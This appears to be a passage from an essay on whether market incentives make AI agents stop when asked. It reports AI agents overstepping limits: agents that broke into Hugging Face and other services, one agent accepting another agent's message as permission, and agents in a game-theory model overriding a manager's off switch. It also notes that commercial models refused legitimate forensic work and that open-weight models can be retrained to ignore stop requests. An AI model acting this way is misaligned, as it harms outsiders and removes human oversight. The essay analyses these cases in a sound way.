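Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not bought the agents or agreed to the test. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, a small nuisance for each that was considerable in total. The agents also took over an application belonging to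 a customer of Modal, another cloud company. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by 28 July OpenAI had found four breached services besides Hugging Face.

OpenAI paid for its own investigation, which used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Experts told Forlini the computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million. But OpenAI may not have spent anything extra, since it could have taken the computing from its existing research budget. Either way, an investigation helps outsiders understand their losses but does not compensate them.

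Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and complete records of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The sum was a request, so it is weak evidence of the size of the damage. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Delangue was not suing.

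In late September, a public-interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's argument that responding to the hack diverted its own work and resources. The group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", and points to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. In the group's view, OpenAI was telling potential victims to pay for protection against risks it had helped create. The group wants a court order to prevent further break-ins, but such an order would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

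Investors may do more than customers to make a developer care about outsiders. Forlini points out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its handling of the incident would probably affect the price. If it listed at $1 trillion, a 1% lower price would cost its owners $10 billion, more than 1,000 times Forlini's best guess for the cost of the investigation. That potential loss is a much stronger incentive than any damages Hugging Face could plausibly have won.

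However, investors can react only to incidents that become public. Hugging Face, a capable technology company, used its own AI systems to detect and analyse the intrusion, but when it announced the attack on 16 July it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and told Hugging Face. A small business might never have noticed the intrusion, and a less forthcoming developer might not have told the victim.

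### Weights that anyone can download

While investigating the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, but their safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run a copy or retrain it. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept its data in-house, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It now advises other companies to have a model like this ready before an attack.

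Refusing a request is different from failing to stop, and Hugging Face had a good reason for wanting a model that would help. But the case shows why a customer may value a model whose developer cannot interfere. Someone with worse intentions gets the same freedom. Even if the developer trained the original model to stop when asked, that person can retrain a downloaded copy to ignore requests to stop from anyone else, and the developer cannot recall or correct it.

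When an agent's weights are open, the third condition fails and the first is weakened. If the download is free, the developer loses no sale when an unhappy user switches to something else. Someone the agent injures may have no seller to hold accountable. For example, the EU's new product liability rules do not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for that product.

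That exception is important, because most businesses will probably never retrain a model themselves. They will rent an open-weight model from a hosting company or buy a finished product that uses one, and these sellers can lose customers. A retailer that runs an agent on its own computers also has excellent external control, since it can switch off the machines without anyone else's help. It could even train the agent to be more deferential than the original.

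Publishing the weights leaves some demand for deference, but it lets each user decide how much the agent defers and to whom. The retailer would probably choose sensibly, at least about its own database. But some users want an agent that outsiders cannot stop, and commercial pressure does not prevent them from having one.

### Whose stop counts

Even customers who care a great deal about control may want it only for themselves. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also concerns the system's effects on other people.

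The retailer's pricing agent might discover that if it never undercuts a certain rival, the rival stops undercutting it. Both shops' prices then rise, which pleases the retailer. If the competition authority orders the agent to halt, the retailer may prefer to keep it running until the lawyers have replied. The agent is directly aligned and stops whenever its manager tells it to, but shoppers pay higher prices. This breaks the fifth condition, because the customer (the retailer) and the public want the agent to stop in different circumstances.

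Some people expect this to be the normal case. They argue that customers want agents that serve them, much as employers hire people to work for them and not for humanity at large. American spending supports this view, since only about 3% of the median household's spending in 2019 went to charity and voluntary gifts. But they also concede that selfish owners usually want their agents to obey the law, if only because they fear punishment, as the retailer might if its pricing agent could land it in court.

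Developers have set their own rules for whose instructions count. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models, Claude should give most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that deploy it, then to users. The order is not strict, and a business cannot turn Claude against its users' basic interests. If these parties disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Claude should stop if it receives a genuine instruction from Anthropic to do so, and should express any disagreement openly instead of resisting.

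OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026. It makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of a model's behaviour, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Under either document, customers get an agent that usually does what they ask but sometimes puts the developer's limits first.

The retailer would be unlikely to ask for such an arrangement. Both companies presumably had several motives for it, including safety and a wish to avoid scandals. Their documents are therefore some evidence that developers will aim for more corrigibility than customers demand, though training may not achieve what the companies intend. Customers seem to tolerate the arrangement, perhaps because a developer so rarely uses its authority over an ordinary office agent that they never notice it. They may be less tolerant when the stakes are higher.

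### The Pentagon's objection

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

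Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what followed, using the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February, and on 3 March he formally declared it a risk to the department's supply chain. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

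The courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government's wider blacklisting of Anthropic was illegal. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision in a separate case (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Two of the three judges found ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as still open in November.

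The dispute was about permitted uses and did not depend on showing that Claude had ignored an order to stop. Anthropic's head of public-sector work testified that the company could neither turn off the military's copy of Claude nor update it without the department's knowledge. But the government's reasoning extends easily to a model's trained disposition. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority and operational control do not belong to "a tech company". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges who later sided with the department worried during the hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Such a customer would consider a model defective if it put its developer's limits above a commander's orders.

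Blanche has a point, because an elected government is more accountable to the public than a private company is, and many people would be uneasy if a company could halt their country's defences. But deferring only to the customer does not protect the people whom the customer wants to watch or attack.

Armed forces may also want some kinds of deference more than any retailer does. A commander needs a weapon that stops when ordered and attacks only permitted targets. Military demand could therefore make agents easier to interrupt and more likely to stay within their authorised scope, while discouraging correction by the developer.

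A developer can turn such a customer down, as Anthropic did when it kept its two bans and lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million. But OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department, and competition between developers makes it harder for any one of them to refuse. The department met the first condition, since it could refuse to buy and so had power over its suppliers, but it used that power against a limit that the developer had set for the sake of other people.

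### When seconds matter

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, later found that Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. An old program on the eighth server kept trading because it did not register that customers' orders had already been filled. Knight's system sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

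This software involved no AI, and the staff certainly wanted it to stop, but they did not know what was wrong. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. The firm lost about $170,000 a second on average, so a switch that halted all its orders within the first minute might have saved most of the money.

Stopping can also be expensive, so the fourth condition may fail here. Suppose a trading agent buys $100 million of shares and is about to sell futures, contracts that would protect the firm if prices fell. If someone halts the agent between the two trades and the market drops by 1%, the firm loses $1 million that the futures would have offset. A halt also leaves the firm holding whatever the agent has already bought. Knight ended its 45 minutes with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars.

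The firm has to decide whether to halt as soon as an alarm sounds or let a person check first. Halting at once is the cheaper policy if

q × r × t > (1 − q) × c,

where q is the chance that the alarm is genuine, r is the loss per second if it is, t is the number of seconds a person needs to check, and c is the cost of a needless halt. Take Knight's $170,000 a second and a person who needs 30 seconds. If a needless halt costs $200,000, the firm should halt at once only if at least 3.8% of alarms are genuine. With less reliable alarms, it would do better to let the agent trade while someone checks.

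A trading firm has little use for an agent that responds well to a typed "stop", because typing it takes too long. The firm will want automatic limits on orders and a switch that cuts the connection to the market. These controls are external to the model, so even strong demand for them might not give developers a reason to train a more deferential one.

Knight's loss fell mostly on Knight and its shareholders, so the firm had a strong commercial reason to install a good stop beforehand. It had not, even though a US rule adopted in 2010 required firms like Knight to have automatic controls on their orders. The SEC fined it $12 million in 2013 for breaking that rule. Since January 2018, a more specific EU rule has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders at every exchange they use. Their monitoring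 systems must also raise alerts within five seconds, in which time a firm losing money at Knight's rate would lose about $850,000.

Two good arguments support a rule here, even though the firm bears most of its own loss. First, safety checks slow trades down slightly, and a firm slower than its competitors misses the best prices. Requiring every firm to install the checks removes that disadvantage. Second, a malfunctioning program moves prices for everyone else in the market, and the firm has no commercial reason to take those participants' losses into account.

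The best counterargument is that the whole industry learns from a disaster like Knight's. The firm needed a $400 million rescue within days, and every competitor could see what a missing stop might cost. Firms would probably have improved their switches without a rule, but only after a disaster, and a rule can reach firms that would rather assume it couldn't happen to them.

### Agents that defer only when alone

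A company that tests its agents one at a time may miss a failure that appears only when they work together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch model to multiple agents. It proves that two agents can each prefer to ask before acting when the other is switched off, yet both act without asking when the other is present.

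In their example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each under the control of its own agent. An agent can launch its campaign by overriding the marketing manager's off switch, ask the manager to decide, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40% going to the first and 60% to the second. The profit is then

0.4 × u₁ + 0.6 × u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the profits that each campaign would make if it ran alone.

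Each agent expects its own campaign to make a profit of 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true profits but does not always choose well. For example, if she were deciding on a single campaign worth 1, she would approve it only about 73% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues show that when an agent's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a lone agent will ask as long as

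|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where μ is the profit it expects, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures how erratic the manager is. Here σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects 0.48 and is therefore just willing to ask. It expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching.

The table below shows the results when both agents are running. The first number in each cell is the profit agent 1 expects, and the second is the profit agent 2 expects. They differ because the agents disagree about the campaigns. The table leaves out scrapping a campaign because it is never an agent's best choice.

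| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Suppose both agents start by asking. Agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2's expected profit is then 0.03 if it keeps asking and 0.10 if it launches too. Once agent 2 has launched, going back to asking would lower agent 1's expected profit from −0.10 to −0.18. Both agents therefore override the manager, and both have lower expected profits than when they were both asking.

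Each agent launches its own campaign without asking the manager so that the manager can't choose to run only the other one, which the agent thinks is bad. Neither agent cares about its own survival or wants power, and both want the firm to make money.

The result depends on how the campaigns affect each other. If each had its own budget and the profits added up, agents that ask when alone would also ask when together, however many there were. But even a small interaction between campaigns can lead an agent to launch without asking. Suppose an agent expects a profit of 0.4 from its campaign, so it would ask when alone, and that running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. If the other campaign is already going ahead, the agent expects its own to add 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so it launches without asking.

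This result depends on the assumptions in the example. The agents are already close to the limit, choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and do not learn from each other. If the manager always chose the best option, asking would never be worse than launching, so the problem comes from the agents' doubts about her judgment. These agents also ask only because they expect to gain from it, whereas a fully corrigible agent would leave the off switch alone whatever it expected the other agent to do. The result is therefore a reason for concern about agents that defer because they calculate that it benefits them.

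The second condition is the weak point of the commercial argument. The firm could test each agent separately, find that both ask for permission, and buy them with confidence. But it would bear the loss when they launched without permission, so it would have good reason to test them together next time or give each campaign its own budget.

That remedy is less available when the agents have different owners. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. Waiting has the higher expected payoff if there is more than a one in three chance that the other system will wait. Neither country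 can inspect the other's system to find out whether it will, and a supplier that promises its customer a deferential system cannot promise anything about the other country's system.

The July incident showed a different problem with groups of agents. One agent hesitated because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Businesses that run several agents at once have good reason to want this too, once they know about the risk.

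### An ordinary office

A medium-sized company that uses an agent to match suppliers' invoices with its orders can switch to another developer's agent when its contract ends. If the agent pays the wrong amount, a supplier complains or the accounts don't balance, and the company bears most of the cost of fixing the error. When something looks odd, the payments can usually wait until the next morning. Neither the developer nor the public has any reason to disagree with the company about when or how the agent should stop.

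All five conditions roughly hold here, although a supplier may not notice that it has been underpaid by a few dollars, and the company has little reason to look for errors in its own favour. Still, if commercial pressure can produce deferential agents anywhere, it should do so in offices like this one.

| Setting | Condition that fails | Likely direction of commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office work | None badly, though small errors may escape notice | Towards agents that stop when asked and stay in scope |
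| Models that only their developer uses | An outside customer can refuse to buy | Towards faster research, and towards deference where disobedience slows that research down |
| Agents that harm outsiders | The loss falls on the customer or returns to the developer | Weak, unless publicity, investors or courts make the developer pay |
| Open-weight models | The same, and refusing to buy has little effect | Towards whatever each user wants |
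| Military use, and other customers that want sole control | The customer wants the same stop that wider safety needs | Towards obeying the customer, and against correction by the developer or the public |
| Very fast markets | Stopping costs less than carrying on | Towards automatic switches, with little effect on training |
| Groups of agents | Customers notice the failures | Towards agents that defer when tested alone |
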